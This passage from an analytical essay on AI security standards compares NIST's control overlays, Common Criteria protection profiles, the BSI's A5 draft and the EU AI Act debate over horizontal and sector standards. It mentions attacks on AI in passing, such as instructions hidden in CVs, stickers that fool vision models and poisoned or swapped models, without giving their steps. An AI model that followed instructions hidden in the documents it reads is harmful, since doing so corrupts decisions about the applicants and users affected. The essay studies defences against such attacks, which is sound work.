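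The combined evidence makes it likely that a short baseline can prevent many ordinary attacks across very different organisations. This counts strongly against the idea that security measures are useful only if they are designed for a specific use.

### How much carries over to AI

Cyber Essentials sets the same five controls for every use, chosen to counter a particular kind of attack. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that the scheme's designers wanted controls against an attacker on the internet using publicly known tools. They judged every proposed addition by whether it would make a tangible difference against that attacker, and kept the list to five partly because each extra control would make the scheme harder and more expensive to follow. The same controls apply to a florist and a law firm because the same criminal can scan both for the same missing update.

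Some attacks on AI are opportunistic. A stranger can send one prompt injection to thousands of email assistants, or upload a doctored model for anyone to download. Intruders can also steal weights through an unpatched server, which the five Cyber Essentials controls already help prevent. Evidence from Cyber Essentials is a reasonable guide to these attacks, but a poor guide to attackers who choose a target because of what the system does, such as someone who studies one bank's loan form or puts stickers on the road sign before a particular sharp bend.

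Updates may also work less well for AI. Installing a software patch usually closes the hole it was written for, but a model retrained against one kind of prompt injection may still be open to a reworded version. ETSI allows for this by requiring security updates only "where possible" and contingency plans for when they aren't. The standard also warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite the controls. This fits badly with Cadzow's statement in the standard's announcement (ETSI, 2026) that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design.

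Evidence for five concrete controls doesn't automatically support the standard's 72 provisions, many of which require a plan, a policy or an assessment that small organisations may struggle to produce. ETSI's guide suggests a formal risk management framework for the company with a chatbot, but treats this as inapplicable to the small team with an open model, which can write down how it assesses risks instead.

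*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) audited three general AI frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. It identified 136 security concerns and scored the frameworks on the severity of the risks, exposure to attack, the share of concerns left unresolved, and root causes. By the paper's count, NIST's framework left 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the British toolkit left 80% of the high-risk concerns unresolved.

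The audit is relevant because ETSI's guide recommends both of those documents for risk assessment. But none of the three is mainly a security standard. NIST's framework covers responsible AI use in general and, as Megas and colleagues point out, refers readers to NIST's separate cybersecurity frameworks for security risks. A high share of unresolved concerns is therefore partly due to security being covered in other documents. The scores also depend on the auditors' judgement of the texts, and don't measure how often organisations that followed them suffered attacks.

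ETSI expects generative AI to need more detail than the baseline provides. When it announced the baseline, it also promised a report, TR 104 159, that will apply the same principles to problems such as deepfakes and leaks of confidential information, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

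## General requirements tailored to a use: overlays and profiles

A baseline leaves each company to decide what "regularly" or "proportionate" means for its own system. Some standards bodies make some of these decisions in advance for a group of similar systems. They select the requirements that matter to the group from a general catalogue and add explanations and values. NIST calls the result an overlay. Certifiers of ordinary IT products have long used something similar, the *protection profile*. The BSI, by contrast, set out to derive general rules from single uses.

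### How NIST builds an overlay

NIST's overlays draw on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems. A *control* is a safeguard, such as logging events or restricting access. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it scans for vulnerabilities. A companion document, SP 800-53B, defines low, moderate and high baselines, which are sets of controls chosen from the catalogue according to how much harm a breach could do.

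NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can tailor controls to a technology, mission or operating environment by selecting controls, modifying them, adding guidance and filling in blanks. NIST's project to write such overlays for AI is called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST renamed it COSIS in October 2026, when federal agencies had to replace "AI" with "SI".

In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the first overlay, which covers predictive AI. To develop the overlay, NIST first matches the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the selected controls, including some from the baseline that need a different explanation for AI.

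For example, NIST links evasion attacks to four controls: analysing the impact of changes, modelling threats, applying lessons from earlier deployments, and setting quality metrics. Under the last of these, an organisation is expected to deploy a model only after it meets "organization-defined quality metrics", which can include resilience to known attacks. NIST doesn't specify an attack or a score. The auditors of the sign classifier also had to choose a score themselves, and they chose 90%.

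The outline works through 11 controls as examples and lists 48 more as candidates. Five of the 11 already belong to the moderate baseline. NIST added a discussion of predictive AI to all 11 and suggested a value for one, but didn't change the wording of any requirement. Under the suggested value, an organisation should scan for vulnerabilities when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment", so it must still choose the intervals itself. A finished overlay may go further, since NIST describes the outline as incomplete.

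### Least privilege in a factory and a hiring office

NIST chose two uses of predictive AI for this overlay. In the first, a model analyses sensor data to predict which machines will fail, and the system issues maintenance work orders. In the second, a model uses job applicants' CVs to predict who will succeed, and automates the first round of screening. Either model may run on the organisation's own computers or on a supplier's.

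*Least privilege* is the rule that people and programs should have only the access they need. For AI systems, NIST extends the rule to models, training software and AI agents as well as human users. It suggests giving each training program, prediction service and monitoring tool its own identity, with access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. Permissions should change over the system's life, because a program that needs the whole dataset during training may need none of it afterwards.

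This text is the same for both uses and mentions neither. The first three rows below describe NIST's use cases, and the last two illustrate what a developer would still have to work out.

| | Predicting machine failures | Screening applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | The organisation's own sensors | CVs from the public |
| Result of a prediction | A work order | Progress or rejection at the first stage |
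| Source of later training data | Maintenance that proved necessary | Outcomes of interviews and hires |
| Possible permissions | Sensors may add readings but not alter old ones; the model may open a work order but not stop a machine | The model may read applications but not staff records; recruiters may record outcomes only for their own vacancies |
| What an attacker can do within them | Send false readings from a compromised sensor | Submit a misleading CV |

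In the factory, an outsider usually has to compromise a sensor or an account before doing any damage, and least privilege limits what the outsider gains by it. In the hiring office, the employer invites strangers to submit material, so restricting access cannot stop an applicant from padding a CV. Least privilege can still keep that applicant out of other people's files. It also makes it harder for a dishonest recruiter to poison the next version of the model by recording false outcomes.

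The same control is therefore worth having in both places, but it covers much more of the danger in one than in the other. A company that read only the general text might not notice this. Some of the 48 candidates would make the difference more obvious. One restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A factory can do both, while an employer can require a format but can't limit applications to people it trusts. Another candidate concerns consent to the use of personal data, which matters for data about applicants but hardly at all for data about pumps.

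### How much of the use do the overlays capture?

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays. Four correspond to types of technology (generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents), and the fifth is for developers. NIST calls these "use cases", but most are much broader than a single use. The predictive category, for example, includes product recommendations, loan decisions and the screening of CVs.

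There are good reasons to divide them this way. Suppose the employer replaces its predictive model with a language model that reads CVs and writes a shortlist. The use hasn't changed, but applicants can now hide instructions in their CVs, so the employer needs a different set of controls. The category also helps indicate the consequences of an error, since an agent can act on its own mistake, while a classifier needs other software or a person to act on its output. NIST expects organisations with several kinds of AI to combine overlays.

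The type of technology is a poor guide to the size of the harm, though. NIST assumes a moderate impact for every system in the series, which under the federal rating scheme means a breach could have a serious but not a severe or catastrophic effect. The same overlay would cover a model that predicts failures in office air conditioning, which probably belongs below that level, and one that predicts failures in a hospital's ventilators, which may belong above it. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it. In the meantime, the hospital would have to choose a stronger baseline itself before using the overlay.

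The predictive overlay's two example uses could partly make up for this, but the outline hardly separates them. NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed four examples, which the outline merged into two. NIST says it tailors the controls to each use case and that organisations should consider refining them further.

The project is also late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target for both IR 8605, the volume on method, and IR 8605A, the predictive overlay, to the quarter ending in June 2026. Neither draft seems to have appeared by early December, when the project's page still had the January outline and its latest news was the change of name. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. By then, it may have to redo part of the first step, because the outline cites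 attack codes from the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, and Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition in November.

### Protection profiles

An overlay is advice from NIST, and organisations can follow as much or as little of it as they like. A customer would therefore learn very little from a supplier's statement that it "used the overlay". A protection profile is stricter, because a manufacturer that claims to meet one has to meet all of its mandatory requirements.

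Protection profiles belong to the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Each profile covers a type of product, such as firewalls or smart cards. A government agency or an industry group usually writes it. The writers first describe the product type and its boundary. They then list the threats the product must resist, the policies it must enforce, and their assumptions about its surroundings. From these they derive objectives, some for the product and others for the people and equipment around it, and show that the objectives together address every threat. They choose requirements from the standard's general catalogue only after completing these steps.

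That catalogue also has blanks. For example, one requirement makes a product react after a certain number of failed logins. A profile can set the number, allow a range or leave the choice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then writes a *security target*, a similar document for one product, and must fill in every remaining blank. A laboratory evaluates the product against the security target, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work. The evaluation method is in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, which DIN (2021) published in a German edition.

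Evaluators don't have to test cases that a profile's assumptions rule out. If a profile for sign readers assumed that only the carmaker could install updates, they wouldn't have to check what happens when someone else does. As with the contract for the taxiing aircraft, the certificate's guarantees apply only if the assumptions hold, and the buyer has to make sure they do.

Buyers sometimes use a certified product outside the conditions its profile assumes. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a certificate for Windows 2000 under the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the US National Security Agency had published in 1999. The profile assumed that users would cooperate and that any connected computer would be under the same management. It also stated that it wasn't suitable against determined, well-funded attackers. Many customers nevertheless connected Windows 2000 to the internet, where most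 computers were under other management. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 and Windows XP machines by exploiting a flaw in a network service.

The evaluation had missed the flaw, so the assumptions weren't the only problem. But a customer who took the certificate to mean "safe on the internet" had misunderstood what it covered. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but the mistake is easy to make because a certificate's headline level is much shorter than its list of assumptions.

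The other common complaint is that evaluations at the middle levels have often taken a year or more and cost manufacturers hundreds of thousands of dollars. The certificate also applies to only one version of a product. A customer who installs a security patch may be safer but no longer has the exact product the laboratory examined. Certification schemes have procedures for minor changes, but these would be hard to apply if a developer retrained a model every week.

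Partly in response, governments moved towards narrower profiles written jointly by manufacturers, laboratories and agencies, with specific tests for each requirement. Since 2014 the countries in the main recognition agreement have accepted one another's certificates only for these joint profiles or for fairly low levels of evaluation. Shared tests make results from different laboratories easier to compare, but a committee has to agree on them for every product type, which brings back the delays of writing a separate standard for each use.

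A profile for an AI product could include the assumption that only authorised staff can reach the server, which a buyer could check. Assuming that inputs will resemble the training data would be more of a problem. It might be tempting to include this assumption because the accuracy figures depend on it, but evasion attacks work by breaking it. A certificate that relied on it would exclude the attacks that customers most need to know about.

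### The BSI's route from uses to general rules

NIST's overlays and the various protection profiles start from a general catalogue. In 2021 the BSI, the association of German TÜV testing companies and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI recommended starting from the uses instead. Their white paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, argued that desirable properties such as robustness and security trade off against one another, and that the trade-offs depend on the task, the data and the model. No general set of criteria was ready, so the three organisations wanted researchers and industry to study a few critical uses first and find the best combination of existing criteria and tools for each. They would then generalise the results into a modular toolbox for other uses, and write technical guidelines and eventually standards.

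A second white paper with the same main title followed in 2022 and introduced the Certification Readiness Matrix. One axis lists the stages of an AI system's life, from planning to operation, and the other lists properties such as security, robustness and explainability. For each cell, experts judge how ready that property is for an audit at that stage. For example, a matrix for systems that read signs might show good methods for checking how developers collected the data but poor ones for testing robustness during operation.

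The matrix describes the state of auditing methods, so a good rating doesn't mean that any product is secure. Comparing matrices can help identify methods that generalise. If experts fill in one matrix for cars and another for medical imaging, and the same cell is rated well in both, the method behind it is a candidate for the toolbox. But the ratings are opinions, and two groups could agree on "ready" while thinking of different tests.

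In July 2026 the BSI published a draft of its AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), which seems to start from general requirements. usd's *A5* (2026), the security consultancy's summary of the draft, describes the first criteria as a baseline module independent of technology and application. The draft is for those who provide, operate or oversee AI systems, and the BSI took comments until the end of August. The audit method follows C5, the BSI's cloud security catalogue, and is based on ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work by auditors.

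In one sense, A5 still follows the order recommended in 2021. By the time the draft came out, the BSI had carried out the vehicle audit with ZF and, as usd reports, published separate catalogues for finance and public administration. A general module could be the second step after these use cases. The word "module" also fits the plan for a toolbox and leaves room for later modules on particular technologies or applications.

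But a general document that comes after specific ones isn't necessarily derived from them. The audit method came from cloud computing, where auditors mostly examine an organisation's controls, and not from the tests on traffic signs. To show that A5 grew out of the use cases, the BSI would have to trace its general criteria back to them and explain why those criteria apply to other uses. A single module covering every application can include the vehicle audit's rule on independent datasets unchanged, but can include its rule on worst-case error only if part of the rule is left blank, to be filled in for each application.

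The BSI's practice was never as orderly as the white paper. Its AI centre, founded in 2019, produced a catalogue for AI cloud services as an initial result. That catalogue groups systems by how suppliers deliver them, so the same group can include a service that translates menus and one that reads X-rays. The BSI has worked on general methods and particular systems at the same time, so A5 looks more like a return to something it had already tried than a reversal. Whether A5 will give more protection than the earlier catalogue probably depends on the modules that follow.

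### Who supplies the missing values, and who checks them?

Tailoring moves decisions about a use to somebody who should know more about it, but that person may also benefit from a lenient answer. NIST's scanning interval is a simple example. Suppose a new vulnerability is equally likely to appear at any time between two regular scans, and nothing prompts an earlier one. If the interval is *T*, the average time until a scan can find it is

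$$\frac{T}{2}$$

An organisation that scans weekly leaves such a weakness undetected for an average of three and a half days, compared with six months for one that scans yearly. Both can say they followed the same control if each has a risk assessment to support its choice.

An assessor can easily confirm that a company wrote down "yearly" and kept to it, but will find it harder to judge whether yearly is often enough. The quality metrics are even harder to judge. The employer would have to justify how many manipulated CVs can be allowed through, and the factory how many false sensor readings its model must withstand. SP 800-53 specifies neither number, and a general security auditor may have no basis for disputing the company's choice.

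A body that represents the people at risk could set the values. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, did this for ordinary SP 800-53 controls. Its Revision 5 baselines set many of the values that the controls leave open. For example, they required monthly vulnerability scans, so a cloud company couldn't choose yearly ones. That worked because the government is the customer and the services have a lot in common. For CV screening, the equivalent might be a labour regulator, which would need the expertise and legal power to set limits.

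Independent auditing is another answer, but auditors don't necessarily judge the values. In the kind of assurance audit A5 adopts, they compare evidence with stated criteria. If a criterion only requires a company to define a suitable threshold and meet it, auditors can check whether the company meets the threshold much more thoroughly than whether the threshold is suitable.

The BSI's earlier AI catalogue, the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, left much of that judgement to customers. According to the catalogue, the BSI writes the criteria and illustrates how an auditor might apply them, but it doesn't choose the auditors, take part in the audits or receive the reports. Customers have to analyse a report and decide whether the result suits their application. A large bank can pay someone to do this, but a small employer is more likely to look for the word "compliant", much as buyers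 of Windows 2000 could look at the certificate and overlook the assumptions behind it.

It also means the BSI can't learn from those reports which values companies chose, or whether one sector consistently chooses weak ones. A scheme that collected the values, even without publishing companies' names, could gradually replace blanks with defaults based on experience.

The TÜV companies plan to sell a more specific check. ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* reports that their joint certification programme will begin regular operation in 2027, after a pilot with a software company, the Baden-Württemberg police and a care advice service. Its "AI Core Check" covers central quality and security requirements for systems that are not high-risk. For a separate certification, "AI Risk Coverage", auditors assess the risks of the system's actual use. They examine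 documents and visit the site to see how the provider limits those risks.

In a survey by the TÜV association, 55% of respondents trusted independent testing organisations most to check AI reliably, and 6% trusted the manufacturers most. The association has an obvious interest in that result, and the survey doesn't measure whether testers find more weaknesses. A site visit lets someone other than the supplier ask why a threshold is set where it is. But the supplier is the tester's customer and can go elsewhere if it dislikes the questions, unless a law or a buyer requires that particular check.

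## The dispute over horizontal standards in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will make some checks compulsory. Whether its strict rules apply to a system depends on the system's purpose, but the rules are worded the same for every purpose. The systems they cover, which the Act calls high-risk, include AI that screens job applicants or scores people for loans. The entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection, so a bank could use very similar models for both tasks and only the credit-scoring model would be high-risk. AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift.

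Article 15 requires every system in the class to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must take measures "where appropriate" against poisoned data and models, evasion attacks, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Article 15 specifies no error rate, attack strength or test method; lawmakers left those to harmonised standards.

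Bezombes and colleagues pointed out, while the Act was still a draft, that security specialists normally judge risk by the likelihood and impact of an attack. The cybersecurity duty in Article 15 of the Act applies only to high-risk systems. An email assistant may attract far more attackers than a model that marks school exams, but the duty covers only the exam marker.

Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars, because the laws on vehicle approval are in Section B of its first annex. Instead, sector laws will eventually incorporate corresponding requirements, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act. The EU has therefore already chosen a vertical approach for the traffic sign assistant.

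### New dates and a late standard

The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers gave the delay in standards as one reason for the postponement.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Commission wanted the duties to start only after it had confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, so providers will have to comply in December 2027 even if they have no standard to follow.

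Some products will be exempt for longer. A company that has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, which is a problem for security because defending against a newly discovered attack may require a different model.

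CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is meant to provide the detail for the cybersecurity part of Article 15. According to DIN's project page, work began in October 2024, and the standard isn't specific to any sector. National standards bodies received the draft for comment in May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in its catalogue entry, and DIN accepted comments until 15 July. The draft doesn't yet provide a presumption of compliance.

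Although the draft is horizontal, its procedure begins with how the particular system is used. The provider describes the system's operating context and the assets that matter for security, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks are relevant before choosing measures. For each of five kinds of weakness, from data poisoning to model flaws, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling an attack. The clauses on adversarial testing cover the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the test and assumptions about what the attacker knows. The draft is considerably closer to a test plan than ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223.

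The committee accepts much of the argument about use. It explains in its introduction that a measure's effectiveness depends on the data, the model, the scale of the system and the operating environment. If a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", the provider may substitute another and justify it in the technical documentation. A carefully written justification could reflect the needs of an unusual product or be an excuse for leaving out an expensive test, and an assessor would need to know the application to tell which.

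The draft is also supposed to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, too short to set separate thresholds for AI used in lifts, lending and exams. The draft covers threats to generative AI in about a page, without the five-part breakdown it gives older attacks, even though prompt injection is among the hardest attacks to stop. The committee may expand either part before the final version.

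The European standard on quality management for AI has moved faster. In June 2026, its catalogue entry showed that the final vote had closed and gave August as the publication date. Rules about how a company organises its work probably depend less on what its AI does, which may explain the faster progress, although the two projects may have differed in other ways too.

### The case for general standards

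The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, wants a few horizontal requirements, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues, who report this position, accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain.

The number of documents is a serious problem for the alternative. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and its provisions on products apply directly alongside eleven sector laws. One cybersecurity standard for each would make 19, and many would still be broad, since the area of employment includes both choosing whom to hire and monitoring staff. The general draft took 19 months from the start of the project to the request for comments. A single committee that wrote 19 standards at that speed, one after another, would need

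$$19 \times 19 = 361 \text{ months,}$$

or about 30 years. Several committees could work at once and borrow text from one another, but they would need many more experts.

General standards also make evidence easier to compare. If a bank and a hospital document an evasion test in the same format, a laboratory can use the same tools for both and a regulator can read both reports. Bezombes and colleagues warned that separate sets of standards for the same property could contradict each other, and cited a survey that had already found more than 250 documents on AI standardisation. With one European standard, a company that sells a document reader to banks, schools and hospitals in several countries could avoid much repeated work. This matters most to small companies, because large ones can afford to prove compliance in their own way.

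The Joint Research Centre also expects general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide providers in choosing tests for a particular use. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a general standard can be this sensitive to context. A general standard could at least require every provider to test with adaptive attacks and report how many attempts the attacker had, but the pass mark would still have to be set for each use.

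### The case for standards written for one use

Bezombes and colleagues argued that the attacks a system has to withstand depend largely on its application or domain, because even attacks that work on many systems often rely on a few weaknesses specific to the system being attacked. They therefore wanted an analysis of each system to determine its security requirements, and sector standards built on horizontal ones where needed. They left open how far an assessor could judge compliance from general AI standards alone.

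This claim is weaker than it may seem, because a horizontal standard can require the system-specific analysis, as prEN 18282 does. Bezombes and colleagues also observed that research on evasion and poisoning wasn't mature enough for complete standards. Sector-specific standards face the same problem. A medical imaging committee can decide which errors matter most, but there is no reliable defence for it to specify.

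Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), makes the stronger proposal to refocus standards on vertical use cases. Gornet argues that the Act covers too wide a range of systems for committees to write precise requirements, and that committees avoid difficult choices by keeping the standards high-level.

Gornet's interviews with members of the committee behind the AI Act standards suggest that commercial interests add to the vagueness. Several members described large companies blocking technical detail, for instance by arguing that the field wasn't ready for metrics. Because the committee works by consensus, a few persistent objectors can hold up a text. One member recalled presenting a proposal and hearing seven objections within ten seconds, from people who represented different countries but worked for the same company.

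These accounts come mostly from critics of the large companies. The companies' own experts defended their role. Some people outside the companies also preferred general text. Some experts from other backgrounds thought the technology wasn't ready for strict rules, and some from civil society preferred to demand transparency. One interviewee feared that precise but badly chosen requirements could destroy businesses.

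Vertical committees might help. Small companies told Gornet that they want specific instructions and that the technology giants, which work across sectors, don't listen to firms that specialise in one. But a committee on hiring software would still work by consensus, and large suppliers could still fill its seats. Academics and civil society groups already struggle to find time and money for one committee. If the work moved to 19 committees, they might be absent from most.

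Lawmakers had a similar argument over the Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas, Parliament proposed moving all the product laws to the sector route that cars follow. The final text moved only machinery. The Commission must write the AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028, and until then manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

### Two proposals for layers

Tamponi and colleagues would keep the horizontal standards for principles and vocabulary, but add "contextual hooks", points where a more detailed document applies. Each domain would have its own list of disturbances a system might encounter, linked to the use, the data and the type of model. The list would also give causes and possible remedies.

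The European standards bodies would also maintain a continually updated repository of tests, metrics and benchmarks. Providers could propose new methods and report their experience with existing ones, letting them share a useful attack test without waiting years for the next edition of a standard. Entries would be advisory until the standards bodies officially adopted them.

MITRE updates ATLAS monthly, which suggests that an organisation can keep such a collection current. Doing so takes sustained work, though, and Tamponi and colleagues themselves describe a comparable OECD catalogue as out of date. Providers would also have an incentive to recommend tests that their own products pass. Because only a cited standard brings a presumption of compliance, a cautious company might prefer an outdated test in the standard to a better one in the repository.

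*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes putting the missing numbers in sector profiles. A horizontal standard would define families of tests, such as how a system performs under stress or on unfamiliar data. A profile for hospitals would then set the pass marks, and one for railways could use the same tests with different marks. Laboratories moving between sectors would keep their tools and expertise.

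Their hospital example is a system that helps decide which patients need attention first. The profile would set a minimum *sensitivity* (the share of ill patients the system flags) and *specificity* (the share of healthy patients it correctly leaves alone), for stated ranges of how common the illness is. The last condition matters a great deal. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of patients who are ill, the share of alarms that are correct is

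$$\frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

With both *s* and *c* at 90%, about 69% of alarms are correct in a hospital where one patient in five is ill, but only about 8% are correct where one in a hundred is. Staff might reasonably trust the alarms in the first hospital and start ignoring them in the second. A general standard can define the test and the formula, but someone who knows the wards has to choose the range and the minimum scores that the system must keep under attack.

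These profiles would serve much the same purpose as NIST's overlays, but Bisconti and Galisai expect each sector to set the values, whereas NIST's outline for predictive AI leaves most of them to the organisation.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act shows about the workload

The EU is already trying a layered approach in the Cyber Resilience Act, its cybersecurity law for products with digital parts. In February 2025 the Commission formally requested 41 standards, some horizontal and some for specific product types. By August 2026 ETSI had 17 drafts for product types such as browsers and password managers.

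ETSI produced 17 specific drafts in about the time that the AI committee took to send one general draft out for comment. This counts against the assumption that vertical standards are always slow. However, the comparison favors vertical standards because ETSI's drafts covered ordinary software security, where engineers have decades of experience. People who write a standard for password managers largely agree on what the product does and what an attacker wants from it. A group writing a standard for AI in hiring would have to decide how many manipulated CVs may get through, with very little research to guide it.

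After the 17 drafts appear, people still have to answer comments on each one, agree on a final text and revise it when attacks change. The Commission limited this work by requesting product standards only for product types that the law classes as important or critical. Other products rely on the horizontal standards. AI standards could follow the same plan, with profiles for the few uses where a successful attack would do the most damage.

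The Omnibus also tries to reduce duplication between laws by requiring the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the aim as letting companies follow one set of standards instead of two. The Commission can also limit a duty in the AI Act where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

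### Who checks which control?

Each additional layer adds a boundary where a control can be omitted. Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge the risk that the sector authority and the digital technology authority will each assume the other is responsible. They recommend cooperation and cross-training, which would help, but there are many such boundaries.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a lift with a connected camera that stops the doors from closing on people. An attacker might replace the camera's AI model through the maintenance link, or put up a sticker that makes the camera fail to detect a child.

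| Control | Who might cover it | How it could go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an intruder replacing the model | Authors of the AI standard or of ordinary cybersecurity standards | One group sees a server problem, the other an AI problem |
| Test whether a sticker can hide a person | AI specialists or lift inspectors | The specialists don't know lifts, and the inspectors have never run an evasion attack |
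| Set the highest tolerable miss rate | Authors of a lift profile or the manufacturer | Nobody has written the profile, and the manufacturer chooses a convenient number |
| Check a free input filter from the internet | The filter's author or the manufacturer | The author has no contract with the manufacturer |

The first row is troubling because protecting the model file is one of the clearest examples of a security measure that works whatever the model is used for. The draft AI standard excludes conventional cybersecurity and describes model poisoning as tampering with pre-trained components used in training. It could therefore be read as either covering or excluding an attack that swaps a finished model on a badly protected server.

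The Omnibus deals with part of this problem. A high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it satisfies certain conditions in that Act. One is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The lift company therefore still has to address the threat from stickers, even if it meets the rules for connected products.

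The Omnibus also makes the AI requirements part of the ordinary assessment of the lift. A *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, has to consider both the lift and its AI, so it can't leave the AI to a separate assessor. This is a good way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't ensure the body knows how to test a vision model. In 2023 Bezombes and colleagues found no standard that adequately covered the skills needed to audit and test AI systems. Notified bodies have until about January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, roughly six months before the duties for lifts begin.

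The manufacturer remains responsible for the free filter. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must normally agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs, but the law exempts most free and open-source components. The manufacturer must itself examine the filter or choose another.

A layered standard could close more of these gaps by naming one owner for every control and setting a default for cases the sector profiles don't cover. For example, if no profile sets a miss rate, the manufacturer would have to justify its own figure and the notified body would have to judge it. Bisconti and Galisai want each clause of a standard traced to the legal provision it supports. This would help assessors find duties that no clause covers, but they would still need the list of owners to see who checks a control that one standard leaves to another.

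Hiring software presents a different problem because its providers generally assess it themselves before sale, without a notified body. Suppose a small firm builds a CV-screening assistant on another company's general-purpose model. A national authority supervises the assistant, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the model. If an instruction hidden in an applicant's CV changes the shortlist, the national authority could blame the model, and the AI Office could blame the assistant's design. Only the small firm knows which texts its assistant reads and what the assistant can do with them, so a hiring profile should make that firm responsible for limiting the damage, however well the model resists prompt injections in its developer's tests.
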